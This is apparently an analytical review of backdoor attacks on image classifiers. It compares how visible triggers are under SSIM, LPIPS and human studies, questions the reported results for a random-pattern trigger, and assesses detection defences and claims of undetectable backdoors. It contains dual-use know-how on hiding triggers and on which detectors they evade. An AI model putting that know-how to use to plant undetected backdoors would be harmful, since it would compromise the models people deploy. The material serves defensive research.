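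SSIM is much less sensitive to a change that is uniform across the window. Raising every pixel from about 100 to about 105 gives a score of 0.999, even in clear sky. On BTSR, the random pattern is made of 14-by-14-pixel blocks, so some windows lie entirely inside one block. This pattern may therefore score higher than a fine-grained perturbation of the same strength, although a person might find the blocks just as easy to see. Small patches also score well because SSIM is averaged over all windows, and an obvious sticker covering 2% of a picture leaves most of them unchanged.

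LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, is a distance in feature space. A program runs both pictures through a trained network, takes the activations of several layers and scales them to a common length. It then computes

LPIPS = Σ over layers of the average over positions of ‖w · (f(x) − f(x′))‖²

where f(x) and f(x′) are the scaled activations of a layer at one position in the two pictures. The weights w come from people's judgements about which of two distorted pictures looks more like an original. Identical pictures score 0. Li and colleagues, who hid text in the last bits of pixel values, adopted LPIPS as a definition of trigger invisibility in 2019.

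LPIPS has no agreed score below which a change is invisible. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) treats scores below 0.29 as well within the limit for invisibility. By that standard, the opaque BadNets patch that Wang and colleagues pasted on a traffic sign would count as invisible, since it scored 0.137. The altered images in *RAID* (2025), a collection for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, average 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40 at budgets of 8, 16 and 32 levels. *RAID* calls none of these changes imperceptible, on the grounds that a low score shows only low measured distortion.

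Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. *Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports an average LPIPS of 0.011 for FGSM with a budget of 8 levels, an eighth of the RAID figure for the same budget. Most of its datasets contain tiny images, and the attacks differ too.

### The pattern against AdvGAN and universal perturbations

The table shows the main comparison by Wang and colleagues. The limit is the largest change allowed to any pixel, in brightness levels out of 255.

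| Dataset | Method | Limit | Success | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Random pattern | 10 | 96.8% | 0.864 | 0.0006 |
| MNIST | AdvGAN | 77 | 58.2% | 0.922 | 0.1808 |
| MNIST | Universal perturbation | 16 | 14.6% | 0.849 | 0.0970 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random pattern | 5 | 93.8% | 0.974 | 0.0043 |
| CIFAR-10 | AdvGAN | 8 | 76.5% | 0.926 | 0.0094 |
| CIFAR-10 | Universal perturbation | 10 | 63.3% | 0.906 | 0.0031 |
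| BTSR | Random pattern | 5 | 99.6% | 0.979 | 0.0031 |
| BTSR | AdvGAN | 10 | 24.3% | 0.967 | 0.00005 |
| BTSR | Universal perturbation | 10 | 24.2% | 0.935 | 0.1049 |

The pattern has the highest success rate on every dataset, but Wang and colleagues had trained the model to respond to it. AdvGAN and the universal perturbation were tested on a model without this training. A complete comparison would test all three methods on both kinds of model, which for CIFAR-10 means six results, and the published table has three of these.

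| Method | Success on a clean model | Success on a model trained on that trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Random pattern | Not reported | 93.8% |
| AdvGAN | 76.5% | Not reported |
| Universal perturbation | 63.3% | Not reported |

The 17-point lead over AdvGAN therefore reflects the effects of both the trigger and the poisoning. Other experiments suggest that the poisoning matters more. When attackers do train a universal perturbation into a model, as in AdvDoor and the work of Liao and colleagues, success is usually between 88% and 100%, about the same as for the random pattern.

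Both competing methods also did worse here than in their original papers. On CIFAR-10, AdvGAN succeeded 94.7% of the time with the same per-pixel limit, and Shafahi and colleagues' universal perturbation caused a network to misclassify about 86% of images with a smaller limit. The networks differed, which may explain some of the gap.

The two papers may also count success differently. Wang and colleagues define it as the share of images that the model assigns to the target class, but the method Shafahi and colleagues published aims for any wrong label. An attack that doesn't aim at the target class would do badly under Wang and colleagues' definition.

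### Visibility figures that disagree

The least visible trigger differs between SSIM and LPIPS on all three datasets. On MNIST, it is AdvGAN's perturbation by SSIM and the random pattern by LPIPS. On CIFAR-10, it is the random pattern by SSIM and the universal perturbation by LPIPS. On BTSR, it is the random pattern by SSIM and AdvGAN's perturbation by LPIPS. Whenever the random pattern ranks second, Wang and colleagues mention only the method it beats in their discussion.

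The pattern's BTSR scores are also in doubt. The preprint gives an SSIM of 0.979386 and an LPIPS of 0.003094 at a magnitude of 5 levels, but a separate comparison with RobNet gives exactly the same scores for CIFAR-10 at 4 levels. The RobNet comparison also includes a BTSR result at 5 levels, with the same success rate of 99.56% but clearly worse visibility scores (SSIM 0.959, LPIPS 0.055). By those scores, AdvGAN's perturbation is less visible than the pattern on both measures, while the universal perturbation is still more visible.

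The MNIST results contain similar repetitions. Wang and colleagues list SSIM and LPIPS scores for one example of each digit, but the ten examples share just four different pairs of scores. All four pairs also appear, identical to six decimal places, in their table for a BTSR traffic sign, where three of them belong to other attacks. For example, the pair for the digit 3 is also the pair for a partly transparent BadNets patch on the sign. The average LPIPS for the ten digits is about 0.028, roughly 50 times the 0.0006 in the main comparison for the same magnitude.

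The published version appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in 2022. Its public abstract repeats the preprint's claims and does not show whether the tables changed. Until someone recomputes the scores, the BTSR and MNIST figures are weak evidence about visibility.

### The pattern against visible patches

Wang and colleagues also compared their pattern with triggers that require backdoor training, which makes the comparison of success rates fairer. They made some of the patches, including the BadNets patch, partly transparent to reduce their visibility, although this can also lower their success rates. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results.

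| Trigger | Success | Loss of clean accuracy (points) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, opaque | 99.9% | 6.7 | 0.896 | 0.0716 |
| BadNets, 70% transparent | 98.0% | 7.1 | 0.971 | 0.0059 |
| BadNets, 90% transparent | 95.7% | 2.9 | 0.992 | 0.0008 |
| Random pattern, 4 levels | 95.3% | 2.4 | 0.979 | 0.0031 |
| Random pattern, 6 levels | 96.5% | 1.4 | 0.968 | 0.0044 |

The faintest BadNets patch matches the pattern's success rate and scores better on both visibility measures. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that transparent patches can do slightly better on CIFAR-10 and note that the original BadNets used only opaque ones. But fading a patch is as easy as drawing a random pattern, so the pattern has no clear advantage over a faded patch for small images.

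They also claim a smaller loss of clean accuracy. However, the loss for BadNets goes down and up as the patch becomes more transparent, which suggests that much of it is chance variation between training runs. In an independent test reported in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned. Their BadNets backdoor lowered clean accuracy by only 0.2 points, from 94.7% to 94.5%.

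The pattern does better on larger images. On a BTSR traffic sign, the pattern at 3 levels had an LPIPS of 0.009. At 70% transparency, a BadNets patch scored 0.046 and the hidden-trigger attack's patch scored 0.014, while an opaque Trojaned NN patch scored 0.176. Wang and colleagues report these differences in their conclusion as ratios of about 5, 1.5 and 20. In their abstract, they claim an improvement of "over an order of magnitude" over all three, which holds only if the pattern is at 2 levels and the patches are opaque. By SSIM, the transparent BadNets patch is slightly less visible than the pattern at 3 levels (0.988 compared with 0.987).

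On BTSR, RobNet's success rate was at most 15.8%, and the model lost 46 points of clean accuracy, more than any customer would accept. The training evidently went wrong, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well RobNet works when properly tuned.

### How often people notice

To test visibility directly, Liu and colleagues ran 20 published attacks on six datasets and asked senior and graduate computer science students at three institutions to inspect the results. The students completed 1,526 questionnaires with about 20 images or image pairs each, giving more than 30,000 judgements in all.

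The questionnaires came in three versions. In the first, participants saw the original and the altered image side by side and said whether they looked identical. In the second, they saw three clean images from the same dataset for reference, then judged single images as benign or suspicious. The third was the same but without the reference images. The table gives the share of images or pairs that participants flagged.

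| Images shown | Side by side | With reference images | Without reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks, average | 75.9% | 62.2% | 67.9% |
| WaNet | 28.5% | 17.8% | 32.6% |
| Trojaned NN, square patch | 98.9% | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| Unaltered images | 5.2% | 12.5% | 23.7% |

Readers need the bottom row to interpret the others. Without reference images, participants caught more attacks but also flagged almost twice as many unaltered images. The gap between the rates at which they flagged altered and unaltered images fell from 49.7 to 44.2 points, so they were more suspicious rather than better at telling the two apart. Liu and colleagues use the higher detection rate to reject the idea that people who don't know a dataset are easier to fool, but the false alarms weaken that argument.

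Most of the supposedly invisible changes were noticeable. Gradient-based perturbations against clean models, mostly with a budget of 8 levels, were flagged 62% of the time side by side and 49% of the time with reference images. Backdoor attacks that used faint noise over the whole picture were flagged more often, 70% to 80% of the time. This group includes AdvDoor and the poisoned training images from Saha and colleagues' hidden-trigger attack. Their visibility is a serious problem for the hidden-trigger attack if somebody inspects the training data.

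WaNet was among the hardest attacks to notice. Guo and colleagues say its warp is invisible because people have difficulty detecting smooth geometric distortions. But in the study by Doan and colleagues, participants who had been told how the attacks work caught about 61% of WaNet's images. Knowing what to look for may affect detection as much as the trigger itself does. The students in the side-by-side test also worked fast, taking a median of 91 seconds for 20 pairs, and a careful inspector might catch more.

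Noise was harder to notice in detailed ImageNet photographs than on plain backgrounds. Participants flagged an Instagram-style colour filter 98.6% of the time when they saw the filtered image beside the original, but only 33% to 39% of the time when they could not see the original.

Liu and colleagues then checked how well the similarity scores predict what people notice. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. (The signs for SSIM are reversed here, because a higher SSIM means a fainter change.)

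| Attacks and viewing condition | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks, side by side | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All attacks, with reference images | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| All attacks, without reference | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Noise attacks only, with reference images | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Noise attacks only, without reference | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The scores are therefore fairly good at ranking one kind of noise against another, but less reliable for comparing noise with patches or filters, as Narisada and colleagues' LPIPS results also showed. This makes the comparison of the random pattern with BadNets and Trojaned NN patches less reliable.

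Liu and colleagues conclude that an average change of 5 to 8 levels per pixel value is noticeable, but they did not test the random pattern, AdvGAN or LIRA. The random pattern at 5 levels does not change the picture's margins, so its average change is about 4 levels, just below that range. But its blocks are coarser than the noise in the study, so people may notice them more easily.

### Newer studies of perception

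*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a study of how visible perturbations are at different budgets. The 330 participants, recruited online, first saw examples of what to look for. Each then judged 50 images, made from ten photographs of birds that each appeared unaltered and with adversarial perturbations of 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels. Participants did poorly on the faintest changes but spotted most of the 4-level changes and more than 80% of the 8-level ones.

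According to these results, the usual budgets for universal perturbations, 8 to 10 levels, are well within what people can see on a 224-by-224 photograph. The random pattern's default settings of 3 levels for BTSR and 4 for CIFAR-10 are near the point where detection becomes likely, and LIRA's budget of about 1.3 levels is well below it. However, the participants were looking for changes and saw every picture in several versions, which probably helped them notice the perturbations.

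Some recent triggers seem to escape notice. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) describes a test in which 20 people, briefed on typical triggers, tried to pick out the one poisoned image in groups of five. They missed it nearly 80% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing. This design has an advantage over asking whether a single image looks suspicious, because a person's general level of suspicion cannot affect the score.

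Online studies also need a way to exclude careless participants. Liu and colleagues first tried Amazon's Mechanical Turk but abandoned it because about half the answers were "different", whether the pairs were identical or completely different. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing altered images on people, includes six attention checks, some of which use obviously modified pictures. It also replaces the yes-or-no question with a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real", which records how sure people are.

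### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair comparison should first give every attacker the same access, so if one may change labels and train the model, the others should be allowed to as well. AdvGAN's generator and the universal perturbation would then each supply the trigger for a poisoned training set, as the random pattern does. Each trigger also needs a test on a clean model, like the one Narisada and colleagues ran, to show how much of its success is due to the backdoor.

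The victim model, its training settings and the target class should also be the same for every trigger. Gradient methods need a rule about whether they may use the victim's gradients or only a surrogate's. Several training runs per trigger would show which differences exceed chance. In Wang and colleagues' results, five random patterns of the same strength lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 0.5 to 2.4 points.

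Holding visibility constant is harder, because changes within the same per-pixel limit can look quite different. The best approach would be to adjust each trigger until people notice them all equally often. If that takes too much work, LPIPS is a reasonable substitute for comparing noise-like triggers. Reporting success at several trigger strengths is also better than reporting it at one, because a single result could make the same attack look either strong or weak. For IU, Lin and colleagues found high success at a PSNR of 28 decibels but lower success at 32 and 34, where the trigger is fainter.

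Researchers also have to decide which images to measure. Tajalli and colleagues point out that some attacks, including Narcissus, use a fainter trigger in the poisoned training images than at test time. For the hidden-trigger attack, Wang and colleagues scored the visible patch, while Liu and colleagues tested the poisoned training images. Both choices are legitimate, but they measure visibility at different stages of the attack.

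The last condition is the poisoning rate. Tajalli and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models at two rates on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Of the attacks in the table, BppAttack hides its trigger by slightly reducing the number of colours, and Blend mixes a faint second image into the picture.

| Attack | Success with 5% poisoned | Success with 0.3% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 86.7% |
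| Blend | 98.9% | 73.5% |
| WaNet | 97.2% | 61.0% |
| BppAttack | 73.6% | 1.0% |

At a poisoning rate of 5%, which Wang and colleagues used, three of the four attacks are almost equally successful, and their success differs clearly only at the lower rate. A higher rate can also make an attack less successful. On CIFAR-10, the Adap-Patch attack succeeded 92.2% of the time at a rate of 0.3% but only 30.1% of the time at 5%.

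Much of this would be easy to do for the methods compared here. The three missing CIFAR-10 results need only two more training runs, one with AdvGAN's generator as the trigger and one with the universal perturbation, plus a test of the random pattern on a clean model. Each training run would take less than half an hour at the speeds estimated from Wang and colleagues' timings.

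## Detecting triggers that people cannot see

A defender can average thousands of pictures to reveal a pattern that is hard to see in any one of them. Wang and colleagues added their random pattern to 2,500 CIFAR-10 training images, moving a given pixel by 4 levels in the same direction each time. If that pixel's value varies between pictures with a standard deviation of about 74 levels, its average over 2,500 pictures varies by only 74/√2,500, or about 1.5 levels, so the 4-level shift would stand out in the average picture.

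In practice, a defender does not know which images to average, and a contractor's customer may never see the images. Defences therefore look for side effects of the backdoor, and each is designed to detect a particular kind. Whether a trigger escapes detection depends mostly on whether it produces that kind of side effect, and much less on how visible it is to people.

### Neural Cleanse: searching for a small trigger

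Neural Cleanse examines a finished model with the help of some clean images. For each class t, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign t to all of them. Tao and colleagues write the search as minimising

L( f(x′), t ) + λ‖m‖₁, where x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

The patch p holds new pixel values, and the mask m sets how much of the patch shows through at each pixel, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The norm ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask values, so the right-hand term keeps the patch small.

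Neural Cleanse assumes that a backdoor acts as a shortcut, so its target class needs a much smaller patch than the other classes do. To compare the classes, the defender computes an anomaly index for each one by dividing its patch size's distance from the median by the typical distance. If the median is 50 and the typical distance is 10, a patch of size 9 has an index of 4.1. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its patch is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

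The defender has to compare classes because clean models also respond to small patterns. Tao and colleagues found an 822-pixel pattern, covering 1.6% of the image, that made a clean ImageNet model classify 70% of loggerhead turtle images as kangaroos.

A trigger that covers the whole picture seems to break the assumption, and Neural Cleanse did miss the random pattern. In a CIFAR-10 model with "dog" as the target class, "dog" had an index of only 0.27. However, the patches in this test had sizes between 0.0003 and 0.0036, while *Universal Soldier* (Xu, Ersoy and colleagues, 2023) reports an average size of about 52 for clean CIFAR-10 models. The two papers may use different scales, or the search may have failed to find a working patch for any class.

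A better search for the trigger can change whether a detector judges a model to be backdoored. Neural Cleanse adjusts the patch and the mask together, and because its formula multiplies them, the search easily gets stuck in a poor solution. Tao and colleagues optimised the pixel changes directly. They tested both methods on four published models with WaNet backdoors, which are triggered by a slight warp of the whole picture.

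| Dataset | Anomaly index, Neural Cleanse | Anomaly index, Tao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.51 | 3.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.74 | 2.25 |
| GTSRB | 1.61 | 2.59 |
| CelebA | 1.03 | 3.04 |

The new method detected all four backdoors, though only narrowly on CIFAR-10, while Neural Cleanse missed them all. Tao and colleagues explain that the networks had learned to respond to simple features such as curly lines, which a small pattern can imitate. The assumption is therefore about what the network learned, which may be simpler than the trigger the attacker designed. Tao and colleagues also report better detection of the backdoor that Li and colleagues hid in the last bits of pixel values.

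### Spectral signatures: looking for outliers

A defender who has the training data can search it for poisoned images. The spectral-signature method uses the trained network to compute features for all images with the same label. It then finds the direction in which these features vary most and removes the images farthest from the average along that direction. This works if the poisoned images form a separate group in feature space that is large enough to determine the direction.

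Saha and colleagues tested the defence on the poisoned images from their hidden-trigger attack. They made the task easier by specifying which class to inspect. That class held 800 clean images and 100 poisoned ones, and the defence removed 135 images in total. It removed none of the poisoned images in eight of the ten class pairs, and 55 and 8 of them in the other two.

Removing 135 images at random would have caught about 15 poisoned ones per pair. The method did worse than chance in eight pairs, which suggests that the poisoned images were less extreme than many ordinary ones. Saha and colleagues say the method failed because the two groups were not separated in feature space.

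The method also could not distinguish images with the random pattern from clean images. On MNIST, it flagged 92% of each. Results on CIFAR-10 and BTSR were similar.

A related defence, activation clustering, sorts the features into two groups and tests whether one of them is poisoned. On BTSR, its best version caught 42% of triggered images and flagged about 1% of clean ones. Wang and colleagues count this as a failure, but it might be useful for cleaning a dataset. At the same rates, it would remove about 96 of the 228 poisoned training images and few clean ones. The remaining 132 poisoned images might still be enough to plant the backdoor.

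### STRIP: overlaying other images

STRIP checks each picture as it reaches the model. It overlays the picture with several others, one at a time, and measures the entropy of the model's predictions:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability the model gives to each class. Entropy is 0 if one class has all the probability and about 3.3 if ten classes share it equally. When ships and cars are overlaid on a picture of a dog, the model's answers should become uncertain or change, but it should keep assigning a triggered picture to the target class. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* that low entropy therefore suggests a trigger. Wang and colleagues state this rule backwards. STRIP assumes that the trigger survives the overlay and affects the model's answer more than everything else in the picture.

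On CIFAR-10, clean images and images with the random pattern had nearly the same entropy, and more than half of the values were close to zero. Evidently, the model stayed confident even when clean images were overlaid, so the test had little chance of detecting any trigger. On MNIST and BTSR, the two groups' entropies differed but overlapped too much for one threshold to separate them. A defender who collected many suspicious images might still notice the difference.

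Xue and colleagues replaced the overlays with a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP), which they computed on the suspect model from 300 clean images and added to each incoming image. The model's label should change for an ordinary image but not for a triggered one. The method needs only two predictions per image, and it detected between 99.6% and 99.9% of triggered images on three datasets.

The method also flags every clean picture on which the UAP fails to fool the model, so a UAP with a fooling rate of 90% would cause false alarms on 10% of clean pictures. It works only if the trigger is strong enough to outweigh the UAP, which is less certain when the trigger is a faint pattern than when it is a patch.

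### Fine-tuning, pruning and other repairs

Some defences, such as fine-tuning, try to remove the backdoor without finding the trigger. The defender trains the model further on clean images with correct labels. These images don't reinforce the backdoor, so the defender expects it to fade as the weights change. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their models for ten epochs, and the success rate of every attack fell further as they used more clean images. The random pattern kept the highest success rate on all three datasets, although BadNets came close on some.

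Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that fine-tuning always works if it goes on long enough, because it eventually amounts to retraining the model. The practical limits are clean data and computing time.

Pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean images, on the assumption that the backdoor relies on them. Wang and colleagues stopped pruning once clean accuracy had fallen by just over 4 percentage points. They also tested two defences that alter the input image. Februus finds and repaints the region that most influences the model's output, and a median filter replaces each pixel value with the median of its neighbourhood. The table gives the results for the random pattern.

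| Defence | Dataset | Attack success before | Attack success after | Loss of clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | MNIST | 96.8% | 74.3% | 4.1 |
| Pruning | CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 97.8% | 4.1 |
| Pruning | BTSR | 99.1% | 95.4% | 4.4 |
| Februus | CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 18.8% | 45.3 |
| Februus | BTSR | 98.7% | 98.6% | 0.4 |
| Median filter, 3-pixel window | MNIST | 96.8% | 95.2% | 0.8 |
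| Median filter, 3-pixel window | CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 99.7% | 65.0 |
| Median filter, 3-pixel window | BTSR | 98.7% | 81.0% | 11.0 |

Pruning weakened the backdoor noticeably only on MNIST. Februus stopped most attacks on CIFAR-10 but also ruined the model.

The CIFAR-10 results for the median filter do not show that the trigger survived. With a window of 5 pixels, clean accuracy was 12.1% and attack success was 99.8%. A model that called every blurred picture a dog would score 10% and 100%, whether or not the pictures contained a trigger. Counting how many filtered clean pictures the model labelled "dog" would have shown whether the filter alone caused this result.

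ABS, the last of the eight defences that Wang and colleagues say their pattern survived, stimulates individual neurons to reconstruct possible triggers. It treats a model as suspicious if its best reconstructed trigger succeeds at least 5 percentage points more often than the best one for a clean model. On MNIST and BTSR, the gap was below 2 points. On CIFAR-10, the best trigger succeeded 34.2% of the time on the backdoored model and 24.8% on the clean one, a gap of 9.4 points, so ABS flagged the backdoored model. On CIFAR-10, therefore, the pattern survives all eight defences only if the model is modified.

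### Universal Soldier: detecting backdoors with UAPs

The link between UAPs and backdoors also helps defenders. If a backdoor acts as a shortcut to the target class, a UAP aimed at that class should need to change the input less for a backdoored model than for a clean one. Universal Soldier, a detector by Xu and colleagues, tests every class for such a shortcut.

For each class, it first computes a targeted UAP from about 300 clean images, using the DeepFool-based algorithm. It then refines the result by minimising

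L( f(x′), t ) − SSIM(x, x′) + ‖m‖₁

This objective resembles the one for Neural Cleanse but also rewards similarity to the original picture. The main difference is that Universal Soldier starts from a perturbation that already exploits the model's weaknesses. Neural Cleanse starts from random values and may end up with a natural feature of the class, such as an airplane's wings, instead of the trigger. In one model with a BadNets backdoor, Universal Soldier's refined perturbation had a size of 4.5 for the target class and an average of 53.8 for the other classes.

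Xu and colleagues tested 240 models, 65 of them clean. The table counts how many models each method flagged.

| Models | Number | Universal Soldier | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, CIFAR-10 | 65 | 0 | 0 |
| Small patch, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 98 | 93 |
| Patch, ten ImageNet classes | 45 | 44 | 44 |
| Latent Backdoor (patch), CIFAR-10 | 15 | 14 | 11 |
| Input-Aware Dynamic (whole image), CIFAR-10 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

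These counts add up to 171 of 175 backdoored models, although the paper's conclusion gives 157 of 160. Universal Soldier detected 23 more than Neural Cleanse, and 15 of those 23 had the only trigger in the test that could cover the whole image. That trigger also varies between images, which makes the result more impressive, but the result comes from one attack on one dataset. The other 160 backdoors used patches, so the test is limited evidence about detecting faint triggers.

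The method also assumes an all-to-one backdoor, which sends every class to the same target. Liao and colleagues' mask affects only one source class, so a perturbation that has to work on all classes might miss the shortcut the mask creates.

### The defender's computation

On the ten-class ImageNet subset, Universal Soldier averaged 267 seconds per model and Neural Cleanse averaged 1,154 seconds. For pictures of the same size, Wang and colleagues took 486 seconds to train AdvGAN's generator, 30 seconds to compute a UAP and 1 second to make the random pattern. The networks and perhaps the hardware differed, but the defender's search clearly takes far longer than making the random pattern. A random trigger lets the attacker skip the gradient computation, but the defender still needs it to search the model.

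The 267 seconds may not include the time needed to compute the initial UAP. Xu and colleagues argue that one UAP works for all models of similar architecture, so the defender needs to compute it only once. But a UAP from another model contains no trace of the suspect model's backdoor, so the refinement would have to find the shortcut by itself.

The attacker's training takes 5 million image passes on CIFAR-10. To search for a trigger, Tao and colleagues ran 1,000 epochs on 100 clean images, or 100,000 passes per trigger. Searching for one trigger per target class would therefore take 1 million passes, fewer than the attacker's training, but searching all 90 pairs of source and target classes would take 9 million. On ImageNet, one GPU would take about three days to search for one trigger per target class and eight years to search all pairs.

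A defender who knew the trigger's layout and magnitude could also try every possible random pattern. Testing all 262,144 versions of the MNIST pattern on 100 images each would take 26 million forward passes, or about 1.5 times the computation the attacker used for training. The BTSR pattern has about 320 random signs, which makes an exhaustive search impossible.

### Newer evidence and claims of undetectability

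The older defences still have the same weaknesses. In their 2025 survey, Abbasi and colleagues conclude that cleaning the data and reconstructing triggers work well against patches that are the same in every picture, but less well when the trigger depends on the picture or the attacker changes the weights directly. Checking incoming pictures can help, but it adds delay and false alarms, and some triggers still go undetected.

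In 2026, Eggen and colleagues tested several defences against a backdoor made by changing a trained model's weights directly. The attacker then optimises a trigger for the altered model, with a penalty that keeps the trigger small. The tests used ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, in 16 combinations of model, dataset and class pair. Neural Cleanse did not detect the backdoor in any of them. This may be because each backdoor affected a single source class, while Neural Cleanse looks for a patch that works on all classes.

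The paper reports that no defence neutralised the attack without making the model unusable, but its results include exceptions. In one ResNet-18 test on tissue images, limiting the size of the weights reduced attack success from 88% to 35%, with clean accuracy allowed to fall by at most 5%. The same trigger succeeded 27% of the time on a clean model, so the defence removed most of the backdoor's effect. In other tests, the backdoor added little even before any defence. On CIFAR-10, the trigger made a clean transformer classify cars as trucks 91% of the time, compared with 95% for the backdoored one.

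The paper's larger claim is about undetectable backdoors. In cryptography, a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from a clean one. Goldwasser and colleagues had proved in 2022 that a very simple type of network, with one hidden layer of random weights, can contain a backdoor that is undetectable even to a defender who can read every weight. Their proof assumes that certain statistical problems are as hard to solve as researchers believe.

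Eggen and colleagues conjecture that something similar holds for modern trained networks, but they do not prove it. A proof would probably require a mathematical description of the weights that training produces, and nobody has one. Their conjecture also depends on several conditions:

- The customer has outsourced the training, has no clean version of the model and cannot train one.
- The backdoor's strength and the size of the altered layer fall within a suitable range, which the researchers cannot yet specify.
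- The claim covers only the model's weights. The trigger in the picture may still be detectable.

A proof that a backdoor is undetectable would mean that no test can show whether it is present. A defender could still act, for example by retraining the model, without knowing whether it has a backdoor.

### Keeping backdoors out

Preventing a backdoor does not require recognising the trigger, but the defence has to match the attacker's access. If the attacker supplies data, the defender can record each image's provenance (where it came from and who changed or labelled it). If a source turns out to be malicious, the defender can then remove all its images, including poisoned ones that look normal and have correct labels. However, these records do not show which sources are trustworthy.

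Clean data do not protect a customer whose contractor trains the model. A customer with enough computing power can avoid this risk by training the model on trusted machines. For a published model, a digital signature can confirm that the file is the one its publisher released, but not that the publisher trained it honestly. Abbasi and colleagues also recommend auditing model files and protecting the hardware, since some attacks change stored weights after the model is in use, and one of them needs to change only a single bit.

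Retraining from scratch on trusted data removes a backdoor no matter how faint its trigger is. Retraining on the same poisoned data stops most of Saha and colleagues' hidden-trigger attacks, but it may reinstall other backdoors, such as Sleeper Agent's.

A defender who cannot trust the training data can try to filter it. Earlier methods trained a model on all the data, used it to find suspicious images, removed those images and trained again. Some also needed a separate set of images known to be clean. *COLLIDER* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2022) combines filtering and training in a single run. At each epoch, it selects the images that seem most likely to be clean and trains only on those.

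It uses two signs of a clean image. Clean images tend to produce gradients similar to those of most other images, but this difference fades after the first few epochs. The method therefore also measures local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which it estimates from the distances r₁ to r_k between an image and its k nearest neighbours in feature space:

LID = −1 / ( average of log(rᵢ / r_k) )

An image with neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 has an LID of about 1.7. An isolated image with neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 has an LID of about 12.5. Poisoned images tend to have higher LIDs because the trigger moves them away from the clean images.

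Dolatabadi and colleagues report a large reduction in attack success. They also report about 25% faster training, because the model trains on fewer images. But like spectral signatures, the method depends on poisoned images being unusual in feature space, and Saha and colleagues show that they aren't always.

Another approach makes no assumption about what poisoned images look like. The defender divides the training set into separate parts, trains one network on each and lets the networks vote. A poisoned image can influence only one network, so three poisoned images can change at most three votes, however well the trigger is hidden. The protection is weak against attackers who supply hundreds of poisoned images, because they could influence every network unless the defender trains hundreds of networks. Each network also learns from less data, which usually lowers its accuracy.
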